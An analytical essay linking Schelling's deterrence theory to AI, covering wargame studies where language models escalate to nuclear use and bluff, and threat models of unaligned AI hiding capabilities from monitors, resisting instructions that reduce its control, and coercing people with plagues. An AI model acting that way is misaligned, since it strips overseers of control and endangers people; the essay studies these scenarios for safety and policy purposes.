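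Khrushchev's plan would also have left the next move to the West. He threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany and let it control the roads to Berlin, which he could do without crossing anyone's line or firing a shot. If the East Germans then turned back a Western convoy, Western governments would have to accept it or force their way through. Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent in tanks, the tanks would burn, and "remember it will be your war".

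In August 1961 the East Germans, with Soviet backing, closed the border and began building the Berlin Wall. It stopped most departures to the West but didn't interfere with the Western garrison or its access routes. The wall stood on the eastern side of the line, so Western soldiers would have had to cross into East Berlin to pull it down, and they did not. Schelling thought this still did the United States some harm, because American statements had led people to expect a stronger response.

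The outcome roughly followed who controlled each area. The West kept what its troops occupied, and the Soviets and East Germans did as they liked in the part they controlled, without either side having to persuade the other that its view of 1945 was correct.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers face a similar difficulty in separating threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees, so telling them apart requires a baseline. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to beat him the next day if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, which is not to be beaten at all.

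Proposals to end the war in Ukraine have the same ambiguity. According to Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world?*, President Trump agreed in August 2025 to back a plan under which Ukraine would give up Crimea and the Donbas in return for peace, though he later retreated somewhat. Peace is something Russia could offer if the baseline is the war already under way, but if the baseline is 2013, when Ukraine held both places and was at peace, Russia was demanding land in return for ending a harm it had caused.

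Choosing a moral baseline doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about that too. The philosopher John Locke held that someone who works on unowned land may claim protection for what he has made, provided he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes this condition as a kind of baseline for judging coercive arrangements. By that test, a man who fences off the only well in a valley and threatens anyone who climbs over is not simply defending his property, and neighbours who climb over for water may be defending themselves.

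International lawyers often start from possession. BIICL, a British institute of international law, treats the status quo as the baseline for applying the United Nations Charter's ban on force to disputed territory, so it has to define the status quo on the ground. If possession alone decided this, a state that seized territory would become its lawful defender as soon as it took control. Other governments can resist that result by refusing to recognise the change. O'Mahoney observes that wars are increasingly faits accomplis, and that other states often do not recognise the results as legal. Refusing recognition preserves the previous holder's claim, but that state still has to compel the new occupier to leave.

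So a defender can be right about who owns something and still lack the defender's advantage. He has that advantage only if he can keep the thing by staying where he is, and the advantage is much stronger if his opponent also thinks the thing belongs to him.

### A rule for owners

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a simple game called Hawk–Dove to study contests between animals. The game shows how much it helps when both sides agree on who owns what. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 6. A Dove displays but retreats if the other animal fights.

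When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, which averages (2 − 6)/2 = −2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get 1 each on average. A population of Hawks and Doves settles at one-third Hawks, where a Hawk earns ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 2 = ⅔ on average and a Dove earns the same, ⅔ × 1 = ⅔.

Now suppose the animals follow the rule that whoever was there first (the owner) fights and whoever comes second retreats. If each animal is the owner half the time, it gets 2 in half its contests and 0 in the others, so it averages 1, and nobody is hurt. The table shows an animal's expected payoff if everyone else follows the rule.

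| Strategy | Against an owner | Against an intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always Hawk | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A lone Hawk does badly because half the time it meets an owner who fights back, and a lone Dove does badly because it shares prizes it could have kept. Neither can do better than an animal that follows the rule, so the rule is stable. It works even if the owner is no stronger or braver than the intruder, because each expects the other to follow it. A defender who refuses to give way and a challenger who accepts this are in roughly the same position.

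The figures would be the same if intruders fought and owners retreated. The game therefore shows that two parties can avoid fighting if they both notice the same difference between them and draw the same conclusion from it. It doesn't show that owners deserve to win, or that they always will.

The rule also fails to restrain a sufficiently reckless intruder. A single animal that loses only 1 when injured, among others that follow the rule and lose 6, does better by always fighting. It averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 when it attacks an owner and still gets 2 when it is the owner, so it averages 1.25 overall, compared with 1 if it followed the rule. An animal benefits from respecting owners only if it would lose more from an injury than the prize is worth, so owners need some other protection against the rest.

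Disagreement about ownership does even more damage, because it can lead careful animals to fight. If both contestants believe they were there first, both will fight when they follow the rule. If this happens in a share *d* of contests and the animals agree about ownership in the rest, an animal that follows the rule earns an average of (1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−2), or 1 − 3*d*. With disagreement in 10% of contests, its average falls from 1 to 0.7.

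A Dove in the same population gets nothing whenever its opponent claims to be the owner, so it earns 0.5 × (1 − *d*). The two strategies do equally well when *d* is 0.2. On these figures, defending what one believes one owns is worthwhile only while at least four-fifths of ownership claims are undisputed. If disputes are more common than that, a Dove, which never defends anything, earns more.

### What nobody owns yet

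When two animals reach an unoccupied prize at the same moment, neither owns it, so the rule doesn't apply and neither can refuse to give the prize up. If both press their claims, each has an expected payoff of −2. If both hold back, the prize is wasted or goes to another animal.

People often settle such disputes by giving the prize to whoever arrives first. This makes ownership clear but encourages a race. Suppose a piece of unclaimed land is worth 2 and each of two settlers has an even chance of reaching it first. Each can expect to gain 1 on average, so either would pay up to 1 to be certain of winning. If both buy faster horses, their chances may still be even, and they may have spent much of the land's value. A settler who is willing to ride through a flooded river has an advantage even if he never threatens anybody, because arriving first makes him the defender.

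Locke's condition is little help when land is scarce, because the first settler cannot then leave as much and as good for the second. The record of land grabs is not very reassuring either, since most of them happened in Altman's grey areas, where a challenger can more easily claim that he is only taking what is his.

A party that hopes to rely on the defender's advantage later therefore has to establish what it owns beforehand, or agree on shares with its rivals. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 instead froze existing territorial claims, so that nothing a country did there while the treaty was in force could strengthen its claim. This was probably easier because few people wanted to live in Antarctica. Agreement is harder when the prize is valuable and one side expects to reach it first, as may happen with resources in space or the wealth that future machines could create. That side has little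 reason to give up its lead, and the others can't deter it from taking something they have never held.

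## How do AI models behave when they make and receive such threats?

Researchers can have AI language models play rival governments in invented crises and record every threat and reply. Unlike a real crisis such as Berlin, these simulations can be rerun with the same players and a different demand. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more detailed simulation, in which the players could threaten one thing and do another.

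### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while Beta had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

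On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it meant to do and then chose what to do. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attack to the nuclear destruction of cities. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and it gained more if the gap between the two options was wide. A lead of 5 points ended the game. Nuclear moves had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

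In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, for example to strike a military target. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Brinkmanship relies on the risk of this kind of accident.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one. Payne describes this as never choosing accommodation or withdrawal. That slightly overstates the result, because 45 of the models' roughly 650 choices were "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to where they were before the crisis. Some of those choices came before anyone had advanced, but a challenger who advances and then returns has given the defender what the defender wanted.

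### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table shows wins and losses, excluding games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
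| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. If deadlines had made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins overall came in deadline games. With a deadline, the median of the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in each game also rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

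GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a simulated contest for mineral rights. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. A cautious player can wait for its luck to change if it has plenty of time, but it has little left to protect once it is about to lose for good. It is then like Ellsberg's decision-makers, who counted every outcome short of victory as equally bad. This may be even truer of a model playing a game than of a desperate government, since the model can lose only the game, whether or not there is a nuclear war.

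Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios' stories. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while two of the four deadline scenarios told players that their nation or regime faced destruction. One of these two also said that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario was partly following instructions.

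The deadlines also surprised opponents who had come to expect restraint. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats Payne counted, and often didn't carry them out. Near the end of one game, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again and refused its demand. GPT-5.2 then chose several nuclear strikes at once, which an accident escalated to all-out war. The earlier empty threats were good evidence for Gemini's conclusion, but they were a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do when it was running out of time.

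Gemini was the only model whose written reasoning explicitly endorsed the madman theory, calling its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". It had the worst record of the three, but 12 games are only weak evidence against the theory.

### Deterrence, compellence or plain force?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone and that nuclear escalation worked mainly as compellence because it gained territory. Schelling's definitions lead to a different interpretation of the same figures.

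Payne measures deterrence by what the opponent did after a nuclear attack. On 28 turns, a model used nuclear weapons and its opponent had a later turn to respond. The opponent de-escalated after four of them, or 14%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 18%, which would be five of 28.) But a state that bombs its opponent to make it back down is trying to compel it, so the 14% is better read as a low success rate for compellence.

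The simulation moved the border towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory option, whatever the other side wanted, so the opponent did not hand over the territory either. Taking territory this way is brute force, like Schelling's bulldozer at the crossroads.

| What Payne measured | Result | Payne's label | In Schelling's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent backs down after a nuclear attack | 4 of 28 (14%) | Deterrence | Compellence |
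| Territory gained by escalating | Automatic under the rules | Compellence | Brute force |
| Opponent backs down after a conditional threat | 77 of 285 (27%) | Threat effectiveness | A mixture of both kinds |

So nuclear attacks took ground by force but seldom made the other side back down. This fits Schelling's view that compelling is hard, but Payne gives no separate success rate for deterrence to compare. The 14% figure is also very uncertain. Even if the 28 turns were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 33%. The count also leaves out every strike that ended a game, because the opponent had no turn left to respond.

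The conditional threats are closer to what Schelling had in mind. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, and either escalated or carried on as before after the other 73%. These figures don't establish Payne's summary that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, because the 73% includes opponents who carried on as before.

If a model warns its opponent not to use nuclear weapons and the opponent keeps fighting with conventional ones, the warning may have worked, but Payne's count treats it as a failure. To tell from the 27% figure whether threats helped at all, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

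### A defender who could not stay put

Payne made Alpha the aggressor and Beta the defender in every game. Aggressors won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both sides had an even chance of winning each game, aggressors would win at least 10 about 41% of the time, so these results give no real evidence that either role had an advantage.

Beta was not a defender in Schelling's sense, though, because it could not keep its territory by staying where it was. A state that answered an invasion with a diplomatic protest lost ground, and none of the 30 options was simply to hold its position and repel attackers. A defender could roughly hold its territory only if it matched the aggressor's level of escalation. The answer to whether a defender must match a reckless opponent was therefore built into the rules, so GPT-5.2's losses when it showed restraint were partly a product of the scoring.

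None of the seven scenarios sets up one side purely as a defender. In one, the two sides competed for minerals that nobody yet owned. In another, each side was told that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack. The closest to a defender is the declining power in two scenarios about a change in world leadership, but in one of these that power is Alpha, which Payne had also made the aggressor.

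One game looked something like a successful defence. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a dispute over an alliance, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The aggressor finished 0.48 points behind, less than a tenth of the margin for a decisive defeat. A real government in Beta's position would probably have been very happy with this stalemate, but Payne's rules always produced a winner, so the side that was slightly ahead won. The aggressor was as cautious as the defender, so we can learn little from this game about how to handle a reckless aggressor.

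### Advice without an opponent

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, avoided the problem of scoring by using short written scenarios instead of a game. They asked eight models to advise real countries in these scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in random order, and no opponent replied.

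Depending on the model, 8–22% of the benchmark answers recommended a nuclear threat and fewer than 2% recommended nuclear use. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000, but it used nuclear weapons in every one of its deadline games for Payne. Deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average, so the number of decisions in each game can't explain a difference this large. The set-up probably affects the model's choices far more than any fixed tendency to use or avoid nuclear weapons.

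The benchmark doesn't separate deterrent threats from compellent ones, and some are hard to classify. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, and the United States can threaten a nuclear response if the attacks continue. Since the attacks have already begun, this threat is partly compellent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose this option and described it as "leveraging nuclear deterrence to compel China to cease its strikes".

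Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended a nuclear threat in about 10% of its answers to the benchmark's questionnaire and never recommended nuclear use. An opponent who knew this might conclude that Claude's threats were bluffs. The benchmark can't test whether they were, because it has no second turn in which the opponent could refuse to comply and Claude would have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

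The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average they recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may be reasonable, since countries have different weapons and policies. The researchers also added two sentences, one describing a threat to the country's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

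The same model often gave different advice when asked again. When asked five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. This inconsistency is a problem for critical risk calculations, which assume that each side has a limit its opponent can at least try to estimate. If a government followed such a model's advice, an opponent who saw the government back down once would learn little about what it would do next time.

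### Giving one side a demand

A small experiment comes closer to separating challengers from defenders. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. Players who set their own aims avoided war, although they made some nuclear demonstrations. When Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both war and demonstrations. But when Red had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

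Those orders made Red a challenger. Extra weapons had not led to war, but a demand to change the status quo did. This is some evidence that the goal a model is given can make it reckless. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell why their results differ from Payne's. We also can't tell from the use of nuclear weapons whether Blue could have kept its territory by refusing Red's terms.

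OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's tournament. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in 54 matches of a strategy game where players could send each other ultimatums. Under later versions of the rules, 78% of matches ended in a nuclear victory. The models sent many diplomatic messages but almost never reached an agreement.

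Ricci attributes this apparent failure of deterrence largely to the rules. Players kept their uranium stocks secret, so a missile couldn't deter an opponent who didn't know it existed. They also launched in secret, and a player who launched alone won outright. The scoring also discouraged surrender. A player who accepted an ultimatum got 0.5 points, while one who fought on got 3 for winning and nothing for losing. Leaving draws aside, accepting gave a higher expected score only if the player's chance of winning was below one in six.

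In wargames with freer rules, a language model may also act as the umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the umpire can itself cause escalation, because a model's wording determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Payne's fixed rules avoid this problem, but they build in a reward for escalation.

All the models in these games were also playing a role. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, so launching them was always the winning move. A model that chooses to launch may be willing to destroy a country or may just be playing the game well.

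## Could an AI protecting human holdings rely on deterrence alone?

The rules of Payne's simulation gave the players no way to hold a border by staying put, yet that is roughly what people would want from an AI that guards what they own. They would want it to refuse the demands of a reckless, unaligned AI without threatening a catastrophe of its own. The argument that such a guardian could do this has four premises:

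1. Humans already hold most of the world's resources.
2. An AI working for them only has to keep those holdings.
3. Keeping them takes deterrence, not compellence.
4. Deterring a reckless opponent does not require matching its risks.

If all four are true, the guardian can be as cautious as the people it works for. But the evidence about deterrence comes mostly from governments, which have cities, armies and careers to lose. An unaligned AI may have nothing comparable to lose.

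### What people give away

Humans hold most of the world's resources today. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* goes further and says humanity holds all the power. If so, AI systems could gain power only if people irreversibly gave some up, which would presumably take a mistake.

Christiano worried about a mistake of this sort in the discussion under his essay. He thought that even if researchers learn how to align AI, people might give their resources to an unaligned system that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Suppose a pension fund lets an AI manage its investments because the AI earns more than the staff did. After ten years, the members still own everything, but nobody at the fund may know how to run it without the AI. If the AI then ignores instructions that would reduce its control, the members have lost control of the fund, though nobody threatened them or crossed a line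 that a guardian could have defended.

The fund's members assumed that owners can keep what they own without doing anything. They could make this true again by keeping trained staff, placing part of the money with another developer's system, and checking every year that they can take back the rest. They would have to start before the AI resists, because after that, getting the money back would require compellence or force.

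### Stopping a minority without copying it

Christiano also said that a majority can sometimes stop a minority without copying what it does. A town, for example, can protect itself from burglars with locks and police. People therefore don't need to be able to use every strategy that an unaligned AI could use, which makes the guardian's job easier than the strategy-stealing assumption suggests.

Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's computing power designs a factory that would double its share within a year, and the design is too complicated for anyone else to copy. People still own the land, the power lines and the port, so they can stop the factory without risking a disaster by refusing to sell the AI any electricity. This works only while the AI needs something that people control, and only if they all refuse, since one seller could be enough to keep the factory running.

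The guardian can also use denial, which limits the harm a threat can do. Suppose a country keeps its only land registry in one data centre, and an attack would have a 50% chance of destroying it, which would cost the country 100. An unaligned AI demands 10 not to attack. An attack would do 0.5 × 100 = 50 of harm on average, so the country should refuse if it thinks the chance of an attack if it refuses is below 10/50, or 20%.

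Now suppose the country keeps three copies in different places and on different software, and an attack on all three has an independent 50% chance of destroying each. The chance of losing every copy is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the average harm falls to 12.5. The country can refuse unless the chance of an attack is above 10/12.5, or 80%. If a shared flaw lets one attack destroy all three copies together, the limit stays at 20%.

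Several analysts at RAND want to protect AI and the rest of society in this way. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry, and building spares. He also wants better protection for infrastructure generally, and plans to keep essential services running when some of their systems fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. These plans mainly concern rival states, but backups such as spare power stations are useful whoever the attacker is.

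Denial works even on an attacker who isn't afraid, so a guardian with good defences is safer than one that relies on deterrence alone.

### An opponent with no stake in the status quo

Deterrence by punishment requires an opponent with something to lose. Suppose an unaligned AI expects its developers to delete it next month and cares about nothing that happens after that. It thinks it has a 2% chance of seizing something worth 100 to it. The attempt is worth 2 on average, and behaving well is worth nothing, so no punishment will stop it.

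People could restore the missing condition by giving the AI a stake. Suppose they promise it something worth 5 for good behaviour, while the attempt is worth 2. If the AI trusts them completely, it will choose good behaviour. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that they will keep the promise, good behaviour is worth 1.5 and it will make the attempt. The promise works only if the AI thinks that chance is above 40%. If the attempt's chance of success later rises to 10%, the attempt will be worth 10, and a promise of 5 won't be enough even if the AI believes it completely.

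Promises like this are hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. The paper's "power shift problem" is that a promise made today must still hold when the promiser is so much stronger that breaking it would do the promiser comparatively little harm. The "type shift problem" is that the people in charge may change, or change their minds.

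An AI deciding whether to trust a human government would have both worries. Once people could control the AI better, it could no longer punish them for breaking their word, and the next government might not feel bound by the last one's promise. Patell and Guest think that "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible to break a promise later, could help in the case they study. Something similar might work for an AI, such as having its reward held by a trustee whom the government can't overrule. Patell and Guest also find that reassurance is easier when adversaries are unsure what they face, because making the worst outcome less likely may then be enough.

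People should give the reward to every AI that behaves well and announce it before anyone makes a threat. Otherwise they would be giving in to blackmail, and other AI systems would learn that threats work.

A reckless opponent with a small stake may still have no reason to carry out a threat after a final refusal, as with the hill farmer and his dynamite. But software might be better than people at binding itself to follow through. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers whether AI systems could make their commitments credible by letting others inspect their code. If an unaligned AI could prove that it would cause a disaster whenever someone refused its demands, its threat would work like a timer it couldn't stop.

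The guardian could use the same technique by showing, before anyone made a demand, that its code would never let it give in. This works only if the opponent looks before committing itself and believes that the code it is shown is the code actually running. Two AI systems that each committed themselves without seeing the other's commitment could become locked into conflict, as the governments of July 1914 did, but much faster.

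Clifton's agenda also discusses *surrogate goals*, which are meant to make threats harmless if they are carried out. Developers might design a guardian to treat the deletion of a worthless file as just as bad as an attack on a city. An opponent could then gain as much by threatening the file as by threatening the city, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The opponent would have to believe that the guardian really had this goal. The guardian also couldn't be more willing to give in to threats against the file than to threats against the city, or it would attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

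### Human fragility

Christiano counted human fragility among the ways an unaligned AI could have an advantage. An AI that threatens to release a plague doesn't need to seize land, money or computers, and the guardian can't make a similar threat in return, because disease doesn't affect data centres. So it is misleading to say that the guardian only has to keep what people hold. It also has to keep people alive, which means protecting their air and food as well as their property.

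In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon notes that governments have some reason not to use disease as a weapon, because they fear retaliation and would have trouble keeping their own populations from getting sick. The second reason would not restrain an unaligned AI, which has no population. Fearon worries mainly about people using AI to make pathogens. He thinks that if everyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious one, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. The difficulty of making and delivering such weapons on a large scale has perhaps held small groups back, but a pathogen that spreads itself would make much of that work unnecessary.

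A demand backed by a plague is still compellence, so the AI would have some of the difficulties Schelling described. It couldn't call back a disease once it had released it, so a plague would work poorly as a punishment meant to stop when people comply. The AI would also have trouble assuring people that complying would end the threat, because nobody can prove that an AI has forgotten how to make a pathogen in the way that inspectors can confirm a government has destroyed a missile.

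These difficulties protect people only if the AI is trying to get something from them. If the AI would do better without people, it has no reason to make a demand, so the guardian cannot protect them by refusing one.

Making people less fragile would restore the guardian's position. Suppose a disease starts with 100 infected people and the number doubles every three days. After 60 days, about 105 million people have caught it. If the guardian detects the disease and stops its spread after 30 days, the number is about 102,000. Fearon hopes that advanced AI will be very good at designing antidotes and vaccines, but someone still has to make and distribute them, and even a vaccine designed in an afternoon won't save many people if it takes six months to produce.

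### Sudden and hidden gains

A guardian can't deter intrusions it doesn't notice. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's computing power and doubles its share every three months by breaking into other people's machines. If the guardian checks once a year, the AI will have 16% by the next check, but if it checks every month, the AI will have only about 1.3% and the guardian can respond while the problem is still small.

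The AI's abilities may be harder to track than its computers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, points out that developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be. Further training or better tools can also make an existing model considerably more capable. Outsiders know even less than developers, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that one country would have more trouble observing another's progress than advocates of deterrence admit. An unaligned AI that expected punishment would also have a strong reason to hide what it could do.

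The guardian must also know whom to punish. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their key needs was to establish who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. If so, the guardian might punish the wrong government and start the war it was trying to prevent.

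Deterrence can keep human holdings safe only if the defender can see an encroachment in time and tell who made it, and here the defender cannot. Monitoring could partly fix this. MIRI recommends setting limits on things that are easier to observe than a model's abilities, such as the manufacture of advanced chips and the concentration of computers in large data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Denial also helps, since a backup works even if nobody finds out who deleted the original.

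Monitoring is less useful against a sudden gain. An AI that goes from harmless to overwhelming between two monthly checks will have crossed the line and become too strong for anyone to enforce it by the time of the second check. People disagree about how likely this is. Mazarr expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give anyone complete control. Gradual progress would give the guardian more time, but it would also help an opponent that uses salami tactics, because each step would look much like the last.

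### Growth, and resources nobody holds

Even perfect protection of what people own now might leave them with a small share of future wealth. Suppose humans own 99 units of wealth and an unaligned AI owns 1. The human economy grows by 3% a year, and the AI's grows by 30% because it uses deserts, the seabed and eventually asteroids that nobody owned. After about 20 years, each has roughly 177 units. Humans are nearly 80% richer and have lost nothing to theft or extortion, but their share has fallen from 99% to half, and ten years later it would be less than a tenth.

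Protecting existing human holdings sounds easy because the task leaves out everything that nobody yet holds. A guardian AI could succeed at it while another AI takes an unclaimed asteroid. People who want the asteroid would then have to make that AI leave, like the victim of a fait accompli.

One remedy is for the guardian to grow just as fast, which is the original strategy-stealing idea. The guardian can sometimes do this without being reckless. If its opponent builds better solar panels, for example, the guardian can build them too. But if the opponent grows faster because it skips safety tests, the guardian can keep up only by skipping them as well, and so taking the same risk. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and a guardian made by one of those companies would be built under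 that same pressure.

The other remedy is to agree on shares beforehand, which would give the guardian a line to defend. The agreement would have to come while the other AI still depends on people for chips and electricity, since later it would have little reason to accept limits. For the same reason, people couldn't count on that AI to keep the agreement unless the guardian grew stronger along with it.

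### Threats that would hurt the people they protect

Suppose an unaligned AI has copied itself onto computers around the world. The guardian could threaten to shut down every electricity grid if the AI attacks. The threat might frighten the AI, but carrying it out would stop hospitals and water pumps. The AI would know that the guardian works for the people who need them, so it might well conclude that the threat was a bluff.

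The guardian could make the threat believable with a trip-wire that cuts the power automatically. But the trip-wire might go off by mistake, which would create the kind of risk people wanted protection from. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40%.

Fearon's answer to coercion by a state with advanced AI has a similar drawback. He thinks a nuclear power could counter any threat to its vital interests by creating a risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. This is a reason to doubt that advanced AI will let one nuclear power dominate another, but it still requires the defender to match the threat. It also might not deter an AI with no cities to lose. For now, such an AI would still need power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war could destroy, so it would have some reason to avoid war until it could build and protect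 its own.

In these cases the guardian has to match the opponent's risk because the only punishment available is a shared disaster, not because the opponent took a risk. It could avoid this if it had ways to punish the AI alone, such as cutting off a power supply that nobody else used. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that governments that want to be able to stop one another's AI projects could similarly build data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. An AI that had already spread to ordinary computers would escape this kind of punishment.

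### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments could much sooner adopt a policy of threatening the people who build such an AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner complete dominance or escaping human control. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that states might not try to seize AI supremacy if they expected this response.

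Whether the threat is deterrent or compellent depends on when a state makes it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their own successors, as an activity worth deterring. A threat meant to keep a state from starting such research is deterrent, but a threat meant to make it stop a project already under way is compellent. A threat meant to make it admit inspectors is also compellent. Sabotage itself is brute force rather than deterrence or compellence, because it needs no cooperation from the target. The prospect of sabotage may still deter by denial, since a government has little reason to pay for a project that its rivals will wreck.

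A risk of sabotage that would keep a government from starting a project may not make it stop one already under way. Suppose a finished project would be worth 100 to a government and would cost 40 to build, and there is a 70% chance that rivals will successfully sabotage it. Before starting, the government can expect 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so it doesn't start. If it has already spent 35, it has only 5 left to spend and can expect 30 − 5 = 25 from carrying on, so it continues. To make it stop, its rivals would have to threaten more than 25 of extra harm, and would then be relying on punishment.

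Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made much the same objection without the figures in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argued that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as suffering the attack, since it loses the project either way. MIRI doubts that sabotage would even end a project. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

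Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy doesn't have to stop a determined rival to be useful. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated small acts of sabotage, other states would learn how determined it was. They think sabotage would be effective because the best AI hardware depends on fragile supply chains and large data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground.

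The two sides also disagree about who is challenging the status quo. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, which would make the saboteur the challenger. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defence to preserve a balance of power. They expect attitudes to change, just as people came to accept nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd to many in 1930.

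Berlin had the same ambiguity. If nobody does anything new, the leading project continues and the balance of power changes, much as East Germany kept losing workers while the border stayed open. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that the saboteur's cause is just. But once a project is running, the saboteur has to make the next move, and the developer gets what it wants if neither acts. The developer therefore has the advantages Schelling attributed to defenders, regardless of its aims.

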